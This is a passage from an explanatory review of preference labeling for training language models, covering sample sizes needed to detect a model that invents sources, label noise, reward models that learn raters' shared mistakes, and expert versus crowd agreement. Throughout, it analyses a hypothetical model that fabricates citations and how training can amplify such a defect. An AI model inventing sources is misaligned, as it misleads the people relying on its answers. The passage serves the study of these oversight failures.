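| 10,000 | 0.016 | 51.6% | 16% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 50.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
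| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 50.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

With 1,000 labels, B could include a made-up source in almost half of its answers and still have a fair chance of being judged equal to A.

Preference labels detect invented sources poorly, partly because raters choose for unrelated reasons in 99.4% of comparisons, and these choices obscure the other 0.6%. If the developer instead asked raters to mark invented sources, and they never raised a false alarm, they would mark 0.6% of B's answers. Checking 500 answers would then give a 95% chance of at least one mark. False alarms remove much of this advantage. If raters also marked 5% of sound answers, the developer would need about 32,000 answers from each version to show that B was worse, which is still far fewer than 632,000 preference labels.

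All of these figures assume that each label adds independent evidence. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, so they are not independent. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was about three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

Many preference labels can likewise come from the same rater. Suppose the 632,000 labels come from forty people, roughly the number who labeled data for InstructGPT, and that B's style differs a little from A's in a way that some raters like and others don't. If their preferences for B vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average of forty raters is uncertain by about 0.8 points. That is nearly four times the 0.2-point margin the developer is looking for. More labels from the same forty people would not reduce this uncertainty, so the developer would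 have to hire more raters.

### Margins between real models

In a preprint, Lee, an independent researcher, estimated how large preference margins are in practice. Most of his data comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors give two unnamed models a prompt and vote for the better answer, and from MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks. He left out ties and kept 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench. He then used the formula to calculate how many votes would be needed to detect each margin with 90% power.

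| | Chatbot Arena margin | Votes needed | MT-Bench margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest tenth of pairs, at most | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| Closest quarter, at most | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| Median pair | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |

Most of these comparisons need few votes. In the median Chatbot Arena pair, the better model won about 82% of the votes, and 26 votes would have been enough to show that it was better. Six of the 34 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and Lee writes that such margins imply at least 500 judgments. But his formula gives 263 for a margin of 0.10. The figure of 500 fits the six pairs' median margin of 0.072, for which the formula gives about 506. So about half of these close pairs need more than 500 votes, and the others need between 263 and 500.

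With so few pairs, the estimates are rough. Lee's 95% interval for the closest tenth of Chatbot Arena pairs runs from 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to about 80 to 800 votes. Ties raise the total further. Voters called a tie about 21% of the time on the close pairs, so getting 506 decisive votes would take about 640 votes. The sample may also favor easy comparisons because, as Lee notes, pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes and so are more likely to reach 200. Most of the pairs also compared different models, and a developer comparing successive versions of one model will probably see smaller margins.

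Lee also concludes that curated prompts make differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. MT-Bench does better in a comparison with equal numbers of votes, which seems to include many more Chatbot Arena pairs, but MT-Bench's margins are smaller at every level in the table above. Lee attributes MT-Bench's advantage to a 1.5-fold reduction in how much results vary between prompts. But almost every Chatbot Arena prompt has only one vote per pair of models, so its variation between prompts also includes disagreement between voters. Adding back the disagreement between voters on the same MT-Bench prompt lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

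Three MT-Bench pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.037, which Lee estimates would take about 1,900 votes to detect. The margin in the example of invented sources is about 18 times smaller, so detecting it would take more than 300 times as many votes.

### Choosing which prompts to label

Detecting a rare difference takes many labels, so an obvious remedy is to collect more of them on the prompts where the models differ. Lee analyzed when this works. The information in a label grows with the square of the margin on that type of prompt, so labels on a few prompts with large margins are more informative than labels on many with small ones. He proves that when the difference is spread evenly over all types of prompt, no way of distributing the labels does much better than matching the natural mix of prompts. When a few types account for most of the difference, a two-stage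 method can do better. The developer first collects a small number of labels on every type, then collects the rest on the types with the largest apparent margins.

Suppose model B invents a source whenever a user asks for references, and never otherwise, and these requests make up 2% of prompts. A developer who suspects this can test those prompts alone with about 250 labels. A developer who doesn't suspect it can still sort all prompts into fifty equally common categories and test each one separately, provided one of the categories is requests for references. Fifty tests produce more false alarms than one, so each needs a stricter significance threshold, 0.1% instead of 5%. This takes about 500 labels per category, or 25,000 in total, compared with 632,000 for a single test on all prompts.

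These savings depend on having the right category. If the developer sorts prompts by language instead, requests for references will be scattered over all the categories and the savings will be small. Lee's test on Chatbot Arena has this limitation because he grouped the prompts into coarse types, such as by language. He replayed the existing votes under both methods and found no benefit from the two-stage one. He takes this as evidence that differences between models are spread evenly over prompts, but we would expect the same result if the differences were concentrated in a way his categories did not capture.

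On MT-Bench, where each question could be treated as its own type, the two-stage method raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are close to the test's 5% false-positive rate, so neither method had much chance of finding a difference with so few votes.

### Human evaluations have often been too small

Researchers in language processing ran into these limits before chat assistants became common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 117 comparisons in 41 papers from a major 2019 conference, in which human raters had scored answers on a scale. In that survey, 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters per item. The researchers simulated this design many times, using realistic amounts of variation between raters and items from several large datasets. With the variation typical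 of most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items were too few to reliably detect a difference between systems smaller than a fifth of the scale.

In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analyzed 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had made between machine translation systems over two years, with about 600 ratings per system on a scale from 0 to 100. For each language pair, they looked for the score difference above which at least 95% of comparisons reached statistical significance. From English to French this was 3.8 points, while the median difference between systems was 1.2. The detectable difference was larger than the median difference in nine of the ten most frequently tested language pairs.

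The team also considered ways to reduce the number of ratings needed. Statistical methods that reduce noise had the same effect as collecting about 1.2 times as many ratings, but the team needed at least twice as many to detect half of the differences. Stopping early on clear cases saved up to 18% of ratings without loss of power. The team had to plan these early checks in advance, because an evaluator who keeps checking and stops at the first significant result will eventually find a difference between identical systems.

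Better raters would have helped only to a point. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) considered a "perfect annotator", who gives each translation the average score that many ordinary raters would give it. About 300 of this annotator's ratings were worth 600 ordinary ones, so random error roughly doubled the number of ratings needed, much as it does in the example with invented sources. But even the perfect annotator would need at least 10,000 ratings to detect a difference of one point, because translations vary in quality from sentence to sentence and a small sample may contain more of one system's good sentences than of the other's.

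Automatic tests have similar problems, but they are easier to reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If two models each solve about half the questions and the evaluator treats their results as separate samples, their scores have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging over many attempts at each question, reduces this threshold to between two and four points. Preference labels already compare both models on the same prompt, so they already get part of this reduction. Averaging over many attempts is harder with preference labels, because a person has to read every additional answer.

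### What a null result can rule out

A small evaluation that finds no significant difference does not show that the two models are equally good. Suppose the developer in the example collects 10,000 labels and they split exactly in half. The 95% confidence interval for the margin then extends about one percentage point either way. With a noticing rate of 30% and an η of 0.16, that interval is compatible with an invented source in nearly 10% of B's answers.

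A significant result from such an evaluation would not be much more informative. With 10,000 labels, the developer has only a 7% chance of getting one. The measured margin would have to be at least 4.8 times the true one to be significant, and about one in eight significant results would favor B, the version with the defect. Card and colleagues describe these exaggerations and reversals as a general consequence of low power, and warn that they distort a field's literature if researchers publish only significant findings.

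Lee recommends collecting 30 to 100 labels as a pilot, estimating the margin from them, and using the formula to decide whether a full evaluation is feasible. In his example, 56% of 50 pilot votes favor one model, so a full evaluation would require about 731 votes. A pilot this size can reveal a large difference but is unreliable for small ones. Its standard error is about seven percentage points, so the true margin could be as large as 0.20, which would require only 67 votes. It could also be zero or favor the other model. Card and colleagues instead recommend calculating power for a range of plausible differences. They advise against calculating it afterwards from the observed difference, because this only restates the significance test.

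A developer who wants to show that two versions are equally good must first decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough labels to exclude it. This can take more labels than finding a difference. If the versions are equal, the developer would need about 780,000 labels for a 90% chance of ruling out a margin of 0.002 in either direction. Even then, the result would apply only to raters' overall preference. If raters liked B's style just enough to offset the invented sources they noticed, the margin would be zero even though B still invented sources in 2% of its answers.

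## What does a reward model learn from labels that are often wrong?

A reward model can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data, because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if most raters share a mistake, the reward model learns it, and training then steers the language model toward it.

### How random mistakes cancel

Suppose a dataset contains 400 pairs in which one answer is in the wrong language, and raters pick the other answer 84% of the time. A reward model fits the same parameters to all the labels, and these pairs share the feature "wrong language", so the fit depends on the overall share of labels that go against that feature. With 400 labels, that share has a standard error of about two percentage points, so there is practically no chance that random errors put the majority on the wrong side. The fitted model can therefore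 score the wrong-language answer lower every time, even though 16% of the labels are wrong.

Random mistakes shrink the gap between scores. If careful raters would prefer the better answer 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of 2.9 points. If someone then flips 30% of the labels at random, the better answer wins only 68% of them, and its lead drops to about 0.75. It still scores higher, and would at any random flip rate below 50%.

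This only works for features that recur. A wrong dose of a rarely prescribed drug may appear in a single pair, and if the rater misses the error, no other label in the data will offset the mistake.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets, and repeated the training with some of the labels flipped at random. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, although the paper describes performance as unaffected until 30–40% were flipped. The percentages of accuracy kept understate the loss, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. For example, a model that keeps 90% of an accuracy of 70% is right 63% of the time, so it has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

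The sample-size formula predicts losses of about this size. An error rate of 30% multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 0.6)², or 6.25, so flipping 30% of the labels is roughly like halving the dataset 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%. Halving it 2.6 times should therefore lower accuracy by about 6% to 12%, and the measured losses were 6% to 15%. The formula doesn't fully explain these losses, because the biggest was in a 7-billion-parameter model even though the larger models gained less from extra data. Part of the reason may be that large networks can memorize individual labels, including wrong ones.

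As more labels were flipped, the reward models also became less confident, and their predicted probability that the chosen answer was better moved toward 50%. This happened faster for models trained on Anthropic's conversations than for some others, and Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's original labels were noisier. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is consistent with this. If it means an error rate of 24.5%, flipping 30% of the labels raises the error rate to about 40%.

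Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label noise affects the language model itself. A large reward model, treated as the ground truth, labeled pairs of answers sampled from a smaller language model. The researchers corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels, then trained the smaller model on them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO fits the language model to the labels without training a separate reward model, so the results apply only indirectly to RLHF with a reward model. Their measure of success was how often the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's, according to the same large reward model.

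Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% noise, and only fell below half when the labels were completely random. In the sample-size formula, added noise also has a larger effect when noise is already high. Going from 10% to 20% noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.8, while going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by four. Crowd agreement implies error rates of 16% to 24.5%, which are in the range where more noise does little damage.

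Gao and colleagues also tried three kinds of noise. One flipped labels regardless of the pair, another caused more mistakes on close pairs, and the third added random error to the scores behind the labels. At the same noise rate, all three did similar damage. But with all three, the better answer was still more likely to win in every comparison.

A more recent experiment used graded labels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced some of them with random ones. Replacing 25% of the labels did not hurt their reward model's benchmark results, and the model still learned something useful when they replaced 50%. A random label on this scale reverses a preference only three times out of seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of all the preferences.

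### Mistakes that lean one way

Consider pairs of answers that are equally good except that one has a certain defect, and let p be the share of raters who choose the defective answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to add

log(p / (1 − p))

to the score of any answer with the defect. This comes to −0.20 if 45% of raters choose the defective answer, 0 if half do, and +0.20 if 55% do.

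Invented sources show how most labels could end up favoring the defective answer. If 30% of raters notice the invented source and their error rate is 0.16, 4.8% of all raters notice it but choose that answer by mistake. The 70% who don't notice may prefer an answer with a source to one without. If 57% of them do, the defective answer gets 45% of all labels. If 72% do, it gets 55%. When fewer raters notice the problem, a weaker preference is enough to give the defective answer a majority. At a noticing rate of 10%, the reward for inventing a source becomes positive once 54% of the raters who miss the problem prefer the answer that has it.

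Reinforcement learning can turn this small reward into a large change in behavior. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward / penalty weight), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The table shows the result for a model that has the defect in 2% of its answers before this training.

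| Raters who choose the defective answer | Learned reward for the defect | Defect rate, penalty weight 0.1 | Defect rate, penalty weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 13% | 53% |

These idealized figures assume that training reaches the best solution and that the defect has no other effect on the score. Still, they show why the sign of the learned reward matters. The trained model could end up with the defect in half of its answers, even though a developer might conclude from a 55–45 split that raters barely care. More labels from the same kind of raters would only make the estimate of +0.20 more precise.

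Training can make invented sources more common even when the reward model has learned a reward of zero for them. This happens when raters prefer longer or more confident answers and those answers also tend to contain more invented sources.

### High test accuracy can hide a bad reward

A reward model must infer which features raters care about from data in which many features occur together. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how this goes wrong in three simulated robot tasks. They generated preference labels from the known true reward in each task, trained a reward model on about 52,000 comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

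| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most training examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model gave higher scores the further the spoon moved in that direction, rather than the closer it got to the mouth. Moving in that direction also brings the spoon closer to the mouth until it passes it, so the reward model did well on test examples, but the trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

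This happened before the researchers added noise to the labels, so noise is not the basic cause, but it made the problem worse. They tried four kinds of noise, including flipping 10% of the labels at random and making more mistakes on close pairs. Test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply. With two kinds of noise, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5%.

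The most likely explanation is that wrong labels cancel out the few examples that distinguish the right feature from a similar one. If only a handful of comparisons show a spoon going past the mouth, a few wrong labels can cancel them out, while thousands of ordinary comparisons keep test accuracy high. Tien and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels in situations like those in the training data, but further from it in the situations that the trained robots reached. These experiments used small reward networks and robot arms, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. But reinforcement learning also moves a language model's answers away from the ones that raters labeled.

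A theoretical result from September 2026 is more optimistic about random noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true reward a model can gain from M comparisons if it may move only a limited distance, K, from the starting model. They measure this distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, and w is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

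gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2wM)})

This limit is the same for perfect and noisy labels. The paper also proves that, with well-chosen pairs and a suitable way of scoring answers, noisy labels can get within a constant factor of this rate of growth, where the constant depends on the amount of noise. The limit grows very slowly. If K is large and every answer is relevant to every prompt, doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the limit by less than 3%.

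The proof relies on the same averaging as before. It compares every pair in a set of answers and ranks each answer by its share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the set would contain 774 answers, each compared with the 773 others, so random mistakes matter little. In preference datasets, each answer usually appears in only one or a few comparisons, so a reward model has to rely on similarities between answers instead.

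Aouad and colleagues also tested their formula by training reward models on labels from a larger reward model, which served as the ground truth. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. They then used each trained reward model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The gain in true reward grew roughly as predicted, though with noisy labels a slightly different formula fit the smallest reward model's results just as well. They left using human labels and training a language model on the rewards to future work.

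The theorem makes strong assumptions: true rewards are independent and normally distributed, pairs are chosen without information about the rewards, and each label is an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry model applied to the true reward. The last assumption means that raters are always more likely to choose the better answer, which is false if 55% of them prefer a worse answer with an invented source. The guarantee then applies to quality as raters see it, with the invented source counted as an advantage.

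*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward lost by choosing answers with the learned reward instead of the true one. If the best answer nearly always wins by a wide margin, cutting the reward model's squared error a hundredfold lowers this bound by a factor of nearly 100. Without any assumption about margins, the factor is only 4.6. The weaker result applies to subtle failures because raters split almost evenly on them. The theory also measures loss by the same reward that generates the labels, so a dangerous error that raters hardly notice counts as a small loss.

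### What a noisy test set can show

Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it agrees with labels that they kept out of training. These labels contain mistakes too. If a is the reward model's true accuracy, η is the error rate of the test labels, and the mistakes are independent, the same reasoning as for two raters gives

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

If 16% of the labels are wrong (η = 0.16), a perfect reward model would score 84% when measured against them. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 80.6%, and one with a true accuracy of 97% would score 82.0%. Improving from 95% to 97% removes 40% of the model's errors but would raise its measured accuracy by only 1.4 points.

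A developer would need about 17,000 pairs per model to detect that difference with 90% power on separate test sets, compared with 2,000 if the labels were perfect. Testing both models on the same pairs takes far fewer. If the models differ on only 2% of pairs, and the better model is right on all of those, about 1,100 pairs with noisy labels would be enough, or 500 with perfect labels.

When most raters make the same mistake, a test set built from their labels favors a reward model that makes it too. Suppose that in 2% of test pairs, the answers differ only in that one cites an invented source, and raters prefer that answer 55% of the time. A reward model that always prefers it will match 55% of these labels, while one that always penalizes it will match 45%. If the two models are equally accurate on the other pairs, the worse model's overall accuracy will be 0.2 points higher. Few developers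 would notice so small a difference, but any who relied on it would choose the worse model.

Some researchers report a ceiling alongside accuracy, to show how well any model could do on labels that raters disagree about. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which two groups of five professional designers compared images made by AI models, reports a ceiling of 74.1%, described as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But the formula divides the majority's vote count by five, so each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. By that formula, the ceiling would be 69% even if the designers chose at random.

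The shares of each kind of split give a corrected estimate of how often a designer agrees with the majority of the other four. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1%, and split 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 4–1 split, four of the five agree with the majority of the others. In a 3–2 split, the two in the minority disagree with the majority of the others, and each of the three in the majority faces a 2–2 tie, which counts as half an agreement. The average is 0.173 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3, or about 60%, compared with 50% for coin tossing.

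The best model on TASTE, a small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the dataset, reached 61.1%. This is far below the uncorrected 74.1% for one designer, but about the same as the corrected estimate. The comparison is approximate because the majority of all five designers is easier to predict than the majority of four.

Zhu and colleagues also calculate a ceiling of 76.7% for a model that gets every 5–0 and 4–1 split right and guesses on the rest. A model could exceed it if some 3–2 splits reflect a real but weak preference. These ceilings measure only agreement with a panel, so a better judge than the panel might score below them.

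### Reward models that account for disagreement

Several recent methods are designed to use rater disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer both an average score and a spread. A 70–30 split can then mean that one answer is slightly better, or that it is much better on average but raters vary widely in how they value it. Preference labels alone cannot determine the scale, because doubling all the averages and spreads predicts the same labels. The paper therefore adds two "anchor" labels for each answer, one recording whether its quality is above a low threshold and the other whether it is above a high one. These labels come from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge.

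With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and training data from HelpSteer3, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.8% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but only from 60.9% to 61.4% on PPE-P, another benchmark. With training data from MultiPref, the same method raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 80.4% but lowered PPE-P accuracy from 59.3% to 58.2%. Without anchors, the method did about as well as an ordinary reward model. None of the ordinary models received the anchor labels, so the improvement may come mostly from the extra information in those labels.

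Learning a spread for each answer's score could help when only a minority of raters notice a defect. In the blue-sky example, seven of ten raters chose the answer with the invented glacier experiment over the plain true one. Suppose the reward model learns a spread of 1 for the first answer and 0.3 for the true one. To fit the 70–30 split, it must give the first answer a mean score about 0.55 higher. But Fang and colleagues got better results when they chose answers by a cautious score, the mean minus a multiple of the spread. Subtracting 1.28 spreads, which gives the score's tenth percentile, puts the true answer ahead by 0.35. The same rule would penalize a harmless style that divides raters, and it does nothing about a fabrication that everyone misses, unless the model that provides the anchors catches it.

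Afsharrad and colleagues use graded labels, which can also give a minority more weight. Their method learns how large a score difference corresponds to each step between "significantly worse" and "significantly better". Suppose "slightly" counts as 1 and "significantly" as 3. If the seven raters who like the answer with the glacier call it slightly better, and the three who notice the invention call it significantly worse, the average grade is −0.2 and the true answer wins. This only helps if raters notice the defect and consider it serious.

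In tests with labels from HelpSteer2, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It was also wrong by much smaller margins, though part of this may reflect a smaller range of scores. Other methods that use graded labels came closer to its results. The best version of the new method had the highest average in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the method tolerates "systematic" noise, even if it affects every label. They use the term for grades that are one level off, as when raters are too harsh. They did not test mistakes that make most raters prefer the wrong answer.

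*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. Reward models give different scores to equally good answers. For example, if a language model is asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. One popular reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, slightly below a player who won nothing that year. Training on such scores teaches a language model to prefer some answers over others that are just as good. The researchers propose grouping similar scores into levels and treating answers on the same level as ties. To decide which scores are similar, they run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much the score varies. On tests of instruction following and mathematics, language models trained on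 the grouped scores were never significantly worse than those trained on the original scores, and were often much better.

Grouping may help when raters slightly prefer a defect, because a learned reward of +0.20 often disappears within a level, and training is then less likely to make the defect more common. But a penalty of −0.20 for a defect that few raters notice disappears just as easily. Viswanathan and colleagues assume in their proofs that differences unrelated to quality are small compared with differences in quality. Subtle failures can violate this assumption, because an invented source may matter a great deal to the user but hardly change the score.

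A reward model needs labels that record a defect in order to penalize it reliably. Developers can ask raters to mark specific problems, but these marks are noisy too. In part of the TASTE dataset, designers marked hallucinations, meaning elements the prompt had not asked for. Individual designers reported a major hallucination in anywhere from 3% to 26% of images, and their chance-corrected agreement on the marks was only about 0.15.

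## Do expert raters catch what crowd raters miss?

Experts could improve preference labels by agreeing with each other more often, which usually means fewer random errors, or by noticing more defects. Most studies measure only agreement. On broad questions about quality, experts don't clearly agree more often than crowd raters do. There is some evidence that experts notice more defects, but it is limited, partly because few studies use errors that were established independently of the raters.

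For subtle failures, noticing the defect matters more than rating consistently. In the earlier example of invented sources, perfect noticing reduced the number of labels needed far more than perfect consistency did. Raters can also improve at one without the other, since experts who all notice a defect can still disagree about whether it makes the answer worse.

### How often experts agree

For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals judge work in their own occupations. The work included spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. For 220 of the tasks, graders compared unlabeled work by language models and a human professional, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, slightly less than the 72–73% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues'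 labelers, who compared short summaries.

The two figures are based on different ways of counting ties. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a win for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and define agreement as one minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader calls a tie and the other names a winner, that counts as half an agreement. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, where agreement was 50% counting all pairs and 75% without ties, this method gives 67.5%. So GDPval's graders may have agreed on more than 70.8% of the pairs where both named a winner. With this scoring, chance agreement is at least 50%, so kappa is at most 0.42.

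The work was also harder to compare than summaries, since the average task would take an expert about seven hours. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. No crowd raters judged the same work, so GDPval does not show whether professionals agree more than other people would. It also does not show how many of a spreadsheet's errors the graders found.

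Medical experts disagree too, even when they only have to decide whether an answer meets one written criterion. In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, physicians made such decisions about model answers in health conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians. The decisions covered 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and usually two physicians judged each case. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. But 77% of all decisions were "met", so two physicians guessing "met" at that rate would agree 65% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.36.

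Almost nothing in the data predicts which cases will split physicians. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. Physicians' verdicts were also no different when they judged cases in their own specialty, but this is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded.

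The paper also attributes 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to a "case-level residual", only part of which is disagreement between physicians. The statistical model includes the physician and the criterion but not the individual case, so the residual also contains real differences between answers, on which physicians may agree. Disagreement about the same case accounts for roughly 60% of the total variation, based on how often physicians split.

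Agreement was lower still among three psychiatrists who rated 360 answers to fictional users with mental health problems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) collected answers from four language models and had the psychiatrists score them from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, such as empathy and potential harm. The psychiatrists had gone over the scales in a 90-minute session beforehand. Reliability was measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 for whether an answer made the model's limits clear to 0.30 for active listening.

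Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, although in their table it was slightly higher on answers that could reinforce hallucinations. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, which had the lowest deviation. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points, so it could be very small.

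These low reliabilities don't carry over directly to preference labels. If most answers are about equally good, small differences between raters account for most of the variation in scores, as they did with the dog examiners. A strict rater also lowers this measure by scoring every answer a point below a colleague, even if both would always choose the same answer from a pair.

### Expert and crowd labels on the same pairs

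In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of the 10,461 pairs, so the two groups can be compared directly. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, analyzed the groups separately and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. This figure appears to include pairs where one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie, which the 27–28% disagreement rate among Stiennon and colleagues' labelers excludes.

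Jha doesn't report how often the two crowdworkers agreed, but we can estimate it. The experts were unanimous on 49.9% of pairs, and both pools were unanimous on the same 27.6% of all pairs. If the two pools' agreement were independent, the crowdworkers would have agreed on about 55% of pairs. Some pairs are easy for everyone, so the true figure is probably lower, and close to the experts'. NVIDIA also used specialist annotators for parts of HelpSteer3, but it calculated its published agreement after filtering.

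Each pool has only two raters, so getting one verdict per pool requires a rule for pairs on which its raters disagree, and Jha tried several. The last column of the table shows how many of the six models change rank when expert labels replace crowd labels.

| When two raters in a pool split | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 |
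| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 |

The first two rows describe the same reversals. If every split counts as a tie, the pools can only choose opposite winners when both are unanimous. They did so on about 265 pairs, which is 9.2% of the 2,885 unanimous pairs and 2.5% of all pairs. The third rule gives a much higher figure because it assigns a winner even when the two raters chose opposite answers. Jha's main figure, 9.2%, doesn't depend on how splits are counted, but it covers only pairs on which raters agreed more easily.

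Random error could produce the 9.2% figure even if the experts saw nothing that the crowd missed. Suppose all four raters came from one pool, and each independently chose the better answer 82% of the time. Any two of them would agree on about 70% of pairs. Two arbitrary teams of two would choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each team was unanimous. In MT-Bench, Jha found that the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 unanimous cases, so two groups of experts contradicted each other nearly as often as experts and crowdworkers did.

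Experts and crowdworkers seem to differ slightly in what they prefer. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Random error alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point if each model appeared equally often. But the labels don't show whether the remaining difference comes from taste or from defects that only one group noticed.

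The order of the six models stayed the same, but a ranking averages thousands of labels, so it can stay the same even if many of the individual labels are wrong. A reward model is trained on each label separately, so a developer can't treat the stable ranking as evidence that the labels are right.

The ranking may also have stayed the same partly by luck. One pair of models was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that it had a 38% chance of swapping places when the pool changed. He puts the chance of any change among the six models at 28%, which can't be right if that pair alone had a 38% chance. The 28% matches a calculation for six models spaced four points apart, whereas using the actual gaps gives roughly 60%. Jha calculates that a change would be almost certain with 20 models spread over the same range.

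Even if two groups of raters were certain to rank models the same way, one group could notice far more failures than the other. In the example of invented sources, the better model wins 50.2% of comparisons when raters notice 30% of those sources, and 50.7% when they notice all of them. That half-point gain is smaller than the narrowest gap between Jha's models.

Other comparisons also measure how closely ordinary raters match experts, rather than what either group notices. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports about 70% consistency between its human annotators and domain experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowdworkers with the original coders from 14 papers on samples of 20 texts each. Chance-corrected agreement with the coders was 0.20 for crowdworkers and 0.33 for language models. The samples contained extra texts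 that were hard to classify, so agreement would probably be higher on typical texts.

### Do experts notice more?

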